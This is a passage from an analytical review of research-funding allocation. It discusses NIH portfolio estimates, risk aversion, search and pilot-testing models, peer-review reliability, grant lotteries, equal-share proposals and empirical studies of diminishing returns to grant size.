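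*Estimating the NIH Efficient Frontier* (Bisias, Lo and Watkins, 2012) applied portfolio theory to NIH funding, treating seven groups of diseases as assets. A group's return was the fall in the years of life that Americans lost to those diseases, converted into dollars and divided by what the NIH had spent on them 9 to 16 years earlier. The estimates use returns for 1980 to 2003.

According to their results, the NIH's actual division of money had 17% less risk than equal shares, with a similar expected return. But a different division could have raised the expected return by 89 to 119% without adding risk, or cut the risk by 22 to 35% without lowering the return. One mix on the frontier gives 42% of the money to cancer, 32% to heart, lung and blood diseases and 27% to the diseases of mothers and children. Compared with the actual division, its expected return is 172% higher and its risk is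 27% higher.

These figures are a weak guide to where the money should go. The estimated return for diseases of the nervous system is negative, largely because deaths from dementia grew so fast, and nobody thinks neurological research caused them. Progress in one field can also make another look worse, since a person who does not die of heart disease will die of something else. Bisias and colleagues left HIV out of the main results because returns jumped so much after a new class of drugs arrived that including it would have distorted the estimates. This is a serious omission, because a few large successes may account for much of the value of research.

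Years of life lost miss illness that disables without killing. The mix with the lowest risk gives 58% of the money to mental illness and substance abuse, probably because research on them hardly affects the death figures in either direction. The theory also assumes that doubling a field's money doubles its return, although Bisias and colleagues expect returns to diminish. It doesn't determine which point on the frontier to choose, either. In finance, the same risky portfolio is best for all investors because they can combine it with safe government bonds. Medical research has no such safe asset, so somebody has to decide how much risk the public should bear.

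### Whether a funder should dislike risk

Snowden responds to risk-averse donors that caution suits choices about their own welfare but not choices they make for others. The same argument applies to research funders. If each project changes the total benefit to other people only slightly, ten projects that each have a 10% chance of saving 100 lives are about as good as ten that are each certain to save 10.

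Greaves and colleagues, whose argument against splitting gifts the previous section described, also show that donors who are risk-averse about their own contribution can prefer a project with worse prospects for the world. Suppose that without the donor's help, the world gets 10 units of value if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Project A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Project B adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 25. With either project there is an even chance of ending up at 10, but the other outcome is 25 with B and only 20 with A, so B is better for the world. A donor who wants to be sure of having made a difference will still choose A.

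People who want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world may seek out projects that will probably achieve nothing. For example, a vaccine against a disease that may never spread is useless in most possible futures but extremely valuable in the worst ones. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes this motive from the wish to avoid making no difference and from a dislike of unknown odds. A cautious funder needs to know which of the three motivates it.

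The forum post *Better difference-making views* proposes ways to repair the preference for making a difference. Most of these proposals let the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available. They could also favour risky projects even more than simple maximising does, so they would give a cautious funder little support.

A better argument for caution is that risky projects are harder to supervise. *The optimal management of research portfolios* argues that a plain comparison of costs and benefits will favour them too much for this reason. When a project with a 5% chance of success fails, the manager can hardly tell bad luck from poor work. Even a funder with no dislike of risk therefore has a reason to mark down the expected value of risky projects. A funder could instead pay for closer supervision or fund people whose past work it already trusts.

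### When only the best result counts

The vaccine example counted each result as a success or failure, while portfolio theory adds up all the results. Dasgupta and Maskin's model covers a case in between, where results vary in quality and society uses only the best. For instance, a factory needs only one production process, so the second best is worth little once the best exists. For a funder who wants the best single result, backing more projects gives more chances of an exceptional one but leaves each project less money to develop it.

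Suppose a project's value is x^b × Z, where x is its grant, b is the funding exponent (which sets how fast returns diminish) and Z is luck. Z has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values dominate the total. The chance that Z exceeds any number z above 1 is z^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. A lower α makes extreme luck more common. At α = 1.5, values of Z above 100 are about 32 times as rare as values above 10, and at α = 3 they are 1,000 times as rare.

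If the funder divides a budget B equally among n identical, independent projects, the expected number with luck above z is n × z^(−α). This equals one when z = n^(1/α), so the best luck among the projects grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). Each project receives B/n, so its value is multiplied by (B/n)^b. The expected best result is therefore roughly proportional to

B^b × n^(1/α − b).

Once n is large enough for this approximation to hold, splitting the budget further raises the expected best result only if 1/α is greater than b. The table gives the exact expected values for b = 0.5 and a budget of 1.

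| Tail exponent α | 1/α | One project | Ten projects | A hundred projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Moving from ten projects to a hundred raises the expected best result by about 45% at α = 1.5 but lowers it by about a third at α = 3. If luck has a thinner tail than in either case, such as an exponential distribution, the best number of projects at b = 0.5 is two, and the gain over a single project is only 6%.

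A funder that adds up all the results would split the budget in both rows, because at b = 0.5 ten times as many projects produce about three times the total value, whatever α is. The case for splitting is weaker if the funder cares only about the best result. The common argument that a funder seeking rare successes must make many small grants therefore holds only if the tail is heavy enough to make up for what each project loses in funding. At b = 0.8, even α = 1.5 is not heavy enough.

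The derivation leaves out fixed costs, which limit the number of projects. Scherer simulated a "dartboard experiment", a search in which the values of outcomes were highly skewed, and found that the best number of trials falls as the cost of each one rises. The derivation also assumes that luck is independent across projects, but a hundred projects that share an assumption may offer little more variety than ten. Nobody knows α for research in general, though venture capital returns offer a rough comparison.

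In most research portfolios, the best result is not the only one that counts. A second-best vaccine may still suit patients who cannot take the best one, and other researchers can learn from a failed attempt what to avoid. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a study of how managers run competing approaches, points out that a parallel strategy can provide better information for a decision as well as insurance against failure. Scherer notes that the case for parallel projects is stronger when results other than the best also have value.

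### Testing before paying in full

So far the funder has committed all the money before learning anything. It can often do better by paying for a small test before deciding. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best order in which to try uncertain projects when only one will be used. He compared the problem to opening closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and contains an unknown reward. The searcher may stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

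In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop two processes. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't need to pay for alpha, and if it fails, the company can still develop alpha. If the company started with alpha and saved only 55, it would still be worth trying omega.

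The general rule gives each project a "reservation price", the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to try the project with that reward as a fallback. It is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. The searcher tries projects from highest reservation price to lowest and stops when the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every project left. If a project costs c and yields R with probability p and nothing otherwise, its reservation price with no interest is R − c/p.

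Outcomes below the reservation price don't affect it, since the searcher can always fall back on something else. A project with a small chance of a very large reward should therefore often come early, even when its expected value is lower. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, adds that the searcher learns more about what to do next by trying the riskier option first. The order matters little in the company's case, where the gain is only 0.4.

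Weitzman lists several things the model leaves out, including parallel search, projects with correlated results, and the chance to abandon a project halfway. Research funders have to deal with all of these.

A rough calculation shows how much testing can be worth. Suppose a funder has $10 million, a full project costs $5 million, and each candidate has a 10% chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worthless. Without testing, the funder can support two projects, with an expected value of 20. Now suppose a $0.2 million pilot shows for certain whether a project is good. The funder can run 25 pilots for $5 million and keep $5 million to fund a good project if it finds one. The chance of finding at least one is about 93%, so the expected value is about 93.

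Much of this gain disappears when pilot results are misleading. In the table, the funder runs twenty pilots and gives $5 million to one project chosen at random from those that pass, or from all twenty if none passes.

| Share of good projects that pass | Share of poor projects that pass | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 88 |
| 50% | 0% | 66 |
| 100% | 10% | 52 |
| 80% | 10% | 46 |
| 80% | 20% | 31 |
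| 60% | 30% | 18 |

Pilots keep most of their benefit even if they miss half the good projects, because about two of the twenty projects are good and the funder needs only one. Letting through a tenth of the poor projects reduces the benefit more, because poor projects are nine times as common as good ones. In the bottom row, the pilots are worse than no testing because the funder gives up one of its two full grants and the tests do too little to improve the choice of the other. To break even here, good projects must pass about 2.25 times as often as poor ones.

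Running the pilots one at a time saves money but takes longer. If the tests are reliable and the funder stops at the first good project, it needs fewer than nine pilots on average, which costs about $1.8 million, but it may have to wait twenty rounds. Scherer's pattern of starting with a small batch and enlarging it also suits this situation.

Sometimes the funder should skip the pilot. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) changed Weitzman's problem so that the searcher may take a box without looking inside, which saves the cost of inspection but risks taking a bad box. This option can change the order of the search and when it should stop. If a $5 million project is already 95% likely to be good, a pilot could save the funder at most $0.25 million on average, so a $0.2 million pilot would bring little gain and delay the work. Pilots are most useful when good projects are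 rare, a test is cheap compared with the full project, and an early result predicts the later one. Some research has no cheap early version, for example when the first informative result requires the whole telescope or a full clinical trial.

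## How well reviewers can pick winners

Most funders choose projects by peer review. Other scientists read and score the proposals, and the funder works down the list until the money runs out. The right place to stop depends on how closely the scores match the real value of the work. If reviewers ranked proposals perfectly, each further grant would go to a worse project. If they cannot tell proposals apart near the cut-off, the next one on the list is as good as the last one funded, and funding more of them lowers quality very little.

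Suppose a funder halves the size of its grants and supports 20% of applicants instead of 10%. If a project's value is a × x^b, where a is its quality and x is the size of its grant, the total value rises when the average quality of the second tenth of applicants is more than 2^b − 1 times that of the first. This threshold is 41% at b = 0.5 and 74% at b = 0.8. Spreading the money therefore loses value only if reviewers can pick out a top group that is much better than the next one.

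### What scores predict

The largest test of this kind, Li and Agha's "Big names or big ideas", used more than 130,000 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-up patents. One standard deviation was about ten percentile points, based on a proposal's rank among those the same committee reviewed. The estimates control for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and university, so the scores contained information that a CV would not show.

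It doesn't matter to a funder choosing a cut-off whether reviewers find good projects by reading the proposal or the CV, so the relevant estimate is the one that doesn't adjust for applicants' records. Comparing only grants from the same committee and year, that estimate was a drop in citations of about 20%. If the second tenth of proposals yields 80% as many citations as the first, funding both tenths with half-sized grants produces more citations in total than funding only the first at full size, as long as b, the exponent relating a grant's citations to its size, is below about 0.85. Citations fell most steeply among the best scores, so the true limit may be somewhat lower.

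*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in these data that scored in the best 20%, because few proposals outside that range are funded today. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing by score would pick the more cited one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Only grants in the top two percentiles received significantly more citations than all those with worse scores, and 17% of the grants with the best possible score received none.

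Both results can be right. The first analysis included grants from beyond the 40th percentile, which reviewers can separate from the best fairly easily. It also compared averages, and a difference in averages can matter over thousands of grants even if it barely helps predict how any one of them will do. Even within the top 20%, the line that Fang and colleagues fitted drops by 96 citations for every ten percentile points, and the median grant had about 128.

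Their finding that scores stop predicting citations at the second percentile is also weaker than it seems. The test required grants at one score to beat those at every worse score, including the next one down. With about 4,900 grants at each score and a standard deviation of about 600 citations, the fitted drop of 9.6 citations per point is smaller than the standard error of a comparison between neighbouring scores. However, the fitted line does not adjust for the year of the grant. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while cut-offs became stricter, which would make good scores look more predictive than they are.

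Data on funded grants understate how well reviewers can pick winners, because rejected proposals produce no results to compare. If scores explained 4% of the variation in output among all applicants, they would explain only about 0.9% among the best-scored fifth (assuming normal distributions), which is close to what Fang and colleagues found. The standard deviation of citations in these data is about twice the mean, so if scores did explain 4%, choosing the best-scored fifth would give an average roughly 55% higher than choosing at random. Nobody can check this directly without funding a sample of proposals that reviewers rejected.

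### How often reviewers agree

If two groups of reviewers would choose different proposals, at least one group has misjudged some of them. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, at 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of the three to five reviews that a typical application received. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

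If scores are normally distributed with a reliability of 0.50, two equally good groups of reviewers who each pick the best 15% of proposals would share only about 38% of their picks, compared with 15% by chance. Better reviewers would not help much. Stable habits such as harshness accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than others.

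Discussion makes reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it doesn't bring different panels closer together. In an experiment that imitated NIH review, Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed the proposal than on the research in it.

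Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that such experiments use only strong proposals. When all the proposals are similar, differences between reviewers will outweigh those between proposals. In real NIH scores covering every application, they found reliability above 0.6, but estimates for the top-quality proposals alone were often zero. This is a good defence of peer review for removing weak applications, but it does not help a funder choosing among strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found the same pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

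### What the competition costs

Academics spend 19% of their research time preparing the grant proposals that reviewers sort, according to a survey of leading US universities cited in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2018). Gross and Bergstrom ask how much of a funding scheme's value this effort uses up.

In their model, each scientist has an idea of some value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. A stronger proposal is more likely to win but leaves less time for research, and a better idea takes less work to turn into a strong proposal. If reviewers judge perfectly, all the winners write proposals of the same strength, just strong enough that the best loser would have to put in as much effort as the grant is worth to match them. A winner with a much better idea needs less effort to reach that strength,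 and so gains more from the grant. When very few proposals win, though, the winners' ideas are hardly better than the best loser's, so the winners put in nearly as much effort as the grant is worth.

The table applies their formulas to their baseline figures, in which ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1 and good ones are rarer than poor ones. The lost effort includes the work of unsuccessful applicants.

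| Scheme | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per funded project | Net gain per funded project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 45% win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Best 15% win | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Best 1% win | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Best 45% enter a lottery, 15% win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Scientists also want grants for promotion and prestige, which makes them work harder on proposals without improving the research. If winning brings a private benefit of 0.25, the loss at a 15% success rate rises to 0.85 per funded project, which is more than the research is worth, so science would be better off without the scheme. Unreliable reviewers reduce the waste when few proposals win, because a scientist with a strong proposal gains less by polishing it further.

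Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers for illustration, so the sizes mean little, but the decline in efficiency when very few applicants win does not depend on them. Two cases fit their view that the prize, rather than the paperwork, determines how hard applicants work. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form, and researchers spent more time applying. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first-stage proposal, but it did not meaningfully reduce the total workload, and they later dropped it.

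### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weaker proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. In the last row of the table, a place in the lottery is worth a third of a grant, so each applicant puts in a third of the effort they would if everyone who qualified won. Three applicants qualify for every winner, so the effort lost per funded project is the same as when 45% win outright. The funded projects are worth less on average than in the 15% contest (0.66 instead of 0.81), but the net gain is more than 50% larger. Reviewers only have to separate weak proposals from good ones, which the evidence suggests they can do.

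Fang and colleagues similarly propose identifying the best 20% of applications and choosing among them at random or according to the agency's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany already use partial lotteries for some riskier research. Gross and Bergstrom suggest cutting the waste differently, by rewarding completed research instead of proposals. Scientists would then compete by doing science, but those who were already successful would have an advantage over newcomers.

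Gross and Bergstrom say that the model does not address whether many small grants are better than a few large ones. Adding a returns curve gives an answer. Suppose there are 100 applicants, and the funder can either give 15 of them full grants or give 45 of them a third of a grant each. A smaller grant attracts proportionally less effort.

| Scheme for 100 applicants | Total net gain |
|---|---|
| Full grants to the best 15 | 2.7 |
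| Full grants to 15 drawn by lot from the best 45 | 4.2 |
| A third of a grant to each of the best 45, b = 0.8 | 5.3 |
| A third of a grant to each of the best 45, b = 0.5 | 7.3 |

With constant returns (b = 1), the small grants would do exactly as well as the lottery. With any diminishing returns they do better, so in this model a lottery makes most sense when projects need a minimum amount of money and the funder cannot split the grants. The comparison overstates how well small grants do because it ignores the fixed cost of each grant and assumes that scientists with a third of a grant do not reapply sooner.

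### Equal shares for everyone

A funder could also skip the competition and divide the money equally among all qualified researchers. The usual objection is that each share would be too small to use. To test this, Vaesen and Katzav (2017) divided the money that governments award through competition by the number of junior and senior faculty, leaving out funds for large shared facilities, specialised institutes and commissioned research.

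| Country | Equal share over five years | Left after paying for PhD students and postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $507,000 | $160,000 |
| United States | $599,000 | $418,000 |
| United Kingdom | $364,000 | $143,000 to $227,000 |

For the Netherlands and the US, the last column assumes that each researcher employs the country's current average number of PhD students and postdocs. The US averages are 0.64 PhD students and 0.2 postdocs per faculty member. Vaesen and Katzav had no averages for the UK, so they used the Dutch ones for the lower British figure and the American ones for the higher. The British figures are also less certain because universities may spend part of this money on faculty salaries. For the Netherlands, Vaesen and Katzav also adjusted the shares for the cost of each field, which gave $290,000 in cheap fields such as law and $715,000 in expensive ones such as medicine.

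They conclude that the fear of spreading money too thinly is unjustified, at least for the Netherlands and the US. Their calculation shows that equal shares could support the same total number of junior researchers in those two countries, but not that the same research could continue. The American share is about $120,000 a year, roughly a third of an R01 over the same period, so a laboratory with six postdocs would have to shrink or pool its money with others. The money left after salaries would have to cover materials, technicians, travel and equipment. The calculation also assumes that universities pay faculty salaries, but many American medical schools expect scientists to raise part of their pay from grants.

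Vaesen and Katzav also consider a compromise in which 60% of researchers, chosen by track record with little or no review of proposals, receive a share. Each would then get two thirds more than if all researchers received equal shares.

### A simulation that favours small equal grants

Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, compared ways of dividing research money in a computer model of 1,000 careers. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital, which stands for success. Talent varies around an average of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 40 years, people meet lucky and unlucky events at random. A lucky event doubles a person's capital with a probability equal to their talent, and an unlucky event halves it. The most successful person usually has fairly ordinary talent and a lot of luck.

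The funder then hands out money every five years. Pluchino and colleagues judge each policy by the share of talented people (those with talent above 0.7) who finish with more than the 10 units they started with. The results below are for a total budget of 80,000 units.

| Who receives the money | Talented people who finish above 10 units |
|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 98% |
| A random 50% | 97% |
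| A random 10% | 67% |
| The most successful 50% | 61% |
| The most successful 10% | 35% |
| Nobody | 30% |

Much of this result comes from how the model measures success. Grant money counts as capital, and under equal shares each person receives 10 units in each of eight rounds. Someone with no talent who never met a lucky or unlucky event would finish with 90 units and pass easily. In another run, giving everyone even 1 unit per round raised the share of talented people who passed from 32% to 69%. About 16% of people in the model meet no events, so without funding they finish with exactly 10 units and count as failures, while any grant makes them count as successes.

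The same measure works against funding people who are already successful. They usually have more than 10 units, so extra money for them cannot raise the number of people above that line, whatever they achieve with it. Funding a random 25% of people therefore scored about four times as high on this measure as giving the same amounts to the most successful 25%.

The funder in the model also cannot see talent and has to rely on past success, which is mostly luck. If it could identify the 160 or so people with talent above 0.7, it could give only them the same 10 units per round. People in the model do not affect one another, so the result would be the same 98%, at a cost of 12,800 units instead of 80,000. Real reviewers fall somewhere between being unable to see talent and seeing it perfectly.

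The model has no diminishing returns either. An event doubles or halves whatever capital a person has, so a unit of money grows at the same expected rate whether its holder is rich or poor, and only talent changes that rate. The most successful people are slightly more talented than average, with a mean talent of about 0.67 for the top person in each run. Giving the money to past winners would therefore work slightly better in this model if the aim were the largest total capital.

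## Studies that compare funding and output across researchers

The models in the last few sections rely on assumptions about how quickly returns diminish. Researchers usually measure this by comparing how much scientists with different amounts of funding publish. Aagaard and colleagues found 3,567 articles in database searches and examined 92 papers closely. Of the 92, 24 were studies of this kind, and 19 of those deal with grant size. In 17 of the 19, larger grants made no difference, went with worse results, or brought returns that flattened or diminished above some amount.

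The other two studies found that output rises with funding. In one, which covers NIH grant holders, the best-funded scientists published considerably more papers than the rest. They could do so even if each extra dollar added less to their output, and neither study tested for a point where returns begin to diminish, so the two don't contradict the seventeen.

A tally of 17 to 2 does not show how fast returns diminish, which a funder needs to know. Ten of the 24 studies only correlate funding with output, without adjusting for other factors, and half of the 24 come from the United States and Canada.

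### Two Canadian studies

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 university researchers who won grants in 2002 from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC). NSERC traditionally gave fairly small grants to most of the country's scientists. Fortin and Currie added up each researcher's grants over four years and counted the papers published in a four-year period starting a year later, the citations to those papers, and how many were highly cited (roughly the top 5% in the field). They plotted output against funding on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line.

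The slope of this line is the percentage by which output is higher when funding is 1% higher. The equal-value-per-dollar test uses this slope, which is not the funding exponent b because the line compares different researchers. By that test, the slope will be 1 if a council has divided its money well. The table gives the slopes and, in brackets, the change in output per dollar from one researcher to another with twice the funding.

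| Field | Papers | Citations | Highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | 0.40 (34% lower) | 0.76 (15% lower) | 0.22 (42% lower) |
| Chemistry | 0.84 (10% lower) | 1.14 (10% higher) | 0.22 (42% lower) |
| Ecology and evolution | 0.39 (34% lower) | 0.73 (17% lower) | 0.43 (33% lower) |

Judged by the number of papers, NSERC had concentrated its money on too few researchers in animal biology and in ecology. The slope for papers in chemistry does not differ significantly from 1, nor do the slopes for citations in any of the three fields. The citation slope in chemistry is 1.14 with a standard error of 0.21, so researchers with twice the funding could plausibly have anywhere from 17% fewer to 46% more citations per dollar. A council that cared only about total citations would have no clear reason to concentrate its money more or to spread it more widely.

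Fortin and Currie also saw signs of a threshold. Below about C$25,000 a year in animal biology and C$16,000 in chemistry, researchers published about the same number of papers whatever the size of their grant. Above those amounts, the number of papers rose roughly in proportion to funding, with slopes of 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry. Fortin and Currie picked the two thresholds by eye and had too few data to confirm them. If the thresholds are real, they weaken their case for many small grants, because the low overall slope in animal biology would come mostly from researchers with very small grants.

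The case for large grants is stronger for rare successes. A researcher with twice the average grant could be expected to get 58% more citations for their best paper than a researcher with an average grant. But two average grants give the funder two chances at a highly cited paper, and researchers with equal funding differ enormously in how well their papers do. As a result, the best paper from one researcher with a double grant got 14% fewer citations on average than the best paper from two researchers with average grants. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation in any measure.

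Mongeon and colleagues, in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, studied 12,720 researchers in Quebec, using records of C$8.1 billion in grants from more than 900 organisations between 1998 and 2012. These records missed much less of each person's funding. When everyone in a field was included, the slopes ranged from 0.08 to 0.32. At 0.32, a researcher with twice the funding produces only 25% more.

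These low slopes depend on a small number of people. When Mongeon and colleagues removed 60 researchers with an outsized influence on the line from the 3,142 in science and engineering, the slope for papers rose from 0.32 to 0.92. The slope for papers among the most cited 10% in their speciality rose from 0.24 to 1.22, which means rising returns. The slopes in health and the social sciences also rose, but none exceeded 0.72.

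The people removed included the 20 best-funded researchers in each field. In science and engineering, these 20 held 22% of the money. On average, they had 40 times as much as their colleagues but published only 5 times as many papers. Many were deans or heads of department, who may have lent their names to applications while others did the research. Even without them, the curves for science and engineering flatten at about C$50,000 a year and begin to fall at about C$300,000, so a single slope near 1 is a rough summary. The evidence here against giving one person very large sums is fairly strong, but the evidence for most researchers is mixed.

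### Where output levels off at the NIH

Jeremy Berg, then director of the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences, compared the NIH funding its investigators received in 2006 with the number of papers they published from 2007 to 2010. The average number of papers rose with funding up to about $700,000 a year, then levelled off or fell. Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018), in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, note that the correlation between funding and papers was only 0.14, so funding explained about 2% of the variation. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, write that Berg gave no statistical evidence for a peak. They think the data show only that laboratories with little money do relatively well.

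Berg also compared investigators by their number of NIH grants. Those with one grant published a median of 11.5 papers and those with two published 23.5, about twice as many. The increase from two grants to three was much smaller. This comparison does not separate the effect of having more money from the effect of holding it in several grants.

Later work at the NIH by Berg's successor, Jon Lorsch, and colleagues found that output levels off at a lower amount of funding than Berg had found. They counted only papers that acknowledged an investigator's grants, and the number of papers rose with funding up to about $300,000 a year but not much beyond that. Berg had counted every paper an investigator published, including work that other funders paid for, which may account for some of the difference.

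In 2017, Michael Lauer, the NIH's deputy director for research at outside institutions, and his colleagues extended the comparison to 71,936 researchers funded between 1996 and 2014. They measured each researcher's support with an index that gives each grant points according to the time it demands, and output by citations relative to other papers in the same field. Output rose with support, but more and more slowly. The NIH used this result to justify a short-lived plan to cap grants per scientist.

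Lauer's team put support and output on logarithmic scales, and Mairesse and colleagues object that a curve can flatten on such scales without showing diminishing returns. Returns diminish only where the slope is below 1. If the slope falls from 3 to 2, the curve is flattening, but doubling the support still goes with at least four times the output.

Wahls's sweet spot of $400,000 a year comes from the work of Lauer's team. Without overheads it is about $270,000, close to the bend that Lorsch's team found. Wahls reports that returns diminish in the same way within separate NIH institutes, among elite investigators, and in research on people and on other organisms. Wahls proposes giving every funded investigator between $200,000 and $800,000. In 2015 these limits would have freed $4.2 billion, enough to support about 10,500 more investigators at $400,000 each.

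The proposal assumes that the newcomers would do as well with $400,000 as current investigators do. Li and Agha found that citations fall by about 20% for every ten percentile points that review scores worsen, which suggests that the newcomers would do somewhat worse. Even so, they could do better than a well-funded laboratory does with its last $400,000.

### Output the grant did not pay for

All these studies start from average returns, which can differ greatly from the return on the next dollar. Cook and colleagues asked biologists at British universities how many people worked in their groups and counted the papers that 398 of these PIs had published in five years. Papers rose with group size in an almost straight line, equal to 10.1 plus 1.9 for each member other than the PI, even though the same data plotted on logarithmic scales had a slope of 0.57, which looks like sharply diminishing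 returns.

| Members besides the PI | Papers in five years | Papers per person, including the PI | Papers added by one more member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Output per person falls as groups grow because the PI's own contribution of about ten papers is spread over more people. Cook and colleagues conclude that a funder would get more papers by paying for more PIs than by enlarging groups, unless a PI costs more than about five times as much as another member. But if a university already pays the PI, the funder decides only where to put the next postdoc or student, and the linear fit predicts the same gain in any group. The kind of member matters more, since a postdoc adds about 3.5 papers in five years and a PhD student about 1.5. Cook and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Cohen and by Seglen and Aksnes, which found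 that papers rose in direct proportion to group size, with little or no fixed contribution from the PI.

Funding that the analyst doesn't know about distorts the slope in the same way. Suppose output is strictly proportional to total funding, and every researcher has C$50,000 a year from other sources. A researcher with a council grant of C$20,000 then has C$70,000 in total, and one with a grant of C$40,000 has C$90,000. The second researcher has twice the grant but publishes only 29% more, which gives a slope of 0.36 even though returns are constant.

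Fortin and Currie argue that other funding would change their conclusions only if it went mainly to people with small NSERC grants. But in this example everyone gets the same amount from elsewhere, and that alone makes returns appear to diminish. The distortion disappears only if other funding rises in proportion to NSERC grants. If it rises faster, returns will look better than they are.

### Fields and institutions

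Research costs more in some fields than in others. Suppose a theoretical chemist with C$30,000 a year and an experimental one with C$120,000 each publish five papers. A study that pools them will find no link between funding and output, even if each would publish twice as much with twice the grant. The equal-value test would then favour moving money to theory, which makes sense only if a paper is worth the same in both fields.

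*How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (Duan, 2022) analyzes physics, geography and management separately, using 739 grants that China's National Natural Science Foundation made in 2011. It compares projects with the most productive ones to find the combination of money and people beyond which adding more is no longer worthwhile. The best grant size in physics was about 600,000 yuan, below the average of 658,000. In geography, it was 657,000 yuan when output was measured by papers and 713,000 when measured by citations, both above the average of 648,000. Management projects needed larger teams but no more money.

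The physics grants in the sample ranged only from 450,000 to 760,000 yuan, so these results don't show what would happen if the foundation halved or doubled grant sizes.

Some studies compare whole institutions. Nakajima, Shudo and Masuda (2022), in *Higher-order rich-club phenomenon in collaborative research grant networks*, linked 7,026 grants that the US National Science Foundation had divided among several universities to the papers they supported. Universities with about 100 or more of these awards earned fewer citations per dollar than universities with fewer awards. But when all the partners on a grant had more than 144 awards, their joint work earned 14% more citations per dollar than those universities' collaborative grants did on average. Joint work among the few universities with more than 299 awards earned 30% less. Nakajima and colleagues did not test whether collaboration caused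 these differences.

Both studies exclude failures. Duan dropped projects that published nothing, and Nakajima and colleagues dropped grants with fewer than five papers. A funder pays for the failures too, so the results will be biased in favor of whichever kind of grant fails more often.

Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026), in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, found that NSERC's total funding rose between 2001 and 2024 while the number of projects fell, especially after 2017. Average funding per project therefore increased.

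### What papers and citations miss

Papers and citations are a poor measure of discovery. A paper on an unfamiliar subject may not be cited for years, and trained students, patents and useful data may bring few citations or none. Aagaard and colleagues think bibliometric measures are biased against novel work and so understate the benefits of spreading money. But these measures also miss the shared instruments and data that large grants can pay for.

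Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, tried to detect new ideas before citations accumulate by counting "emerging keywords", the 5% of subject terms in the medical database PubMed whose use was growing fastest in a given year. They matched 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine to the grant holders' papers from three years before each award to six years after it. Researchers with larger grants generally published more emerging keywords, but the number per yen was highest for grants of less than 5 million yen a year, the smallest class.

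This result has the same weakness as the averages above. Ohniwa and colleagues divided the number of keywords that a grant holder published after the award by the size of the grant, so a small grant gets credit for work that would have appeared without it. A scientist may also have adopted a fashionable term after others made it popular.

A better-known alternative is the disruption index, which compares the later papers that cite a given paper with those that cite the works in its reference list. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. The index is

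(F − B) / (F + B + R).

If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only its references, the index is 0.2. The reasoning is that a paper has displaced earlier work if people cite it without also citing the work it built on.

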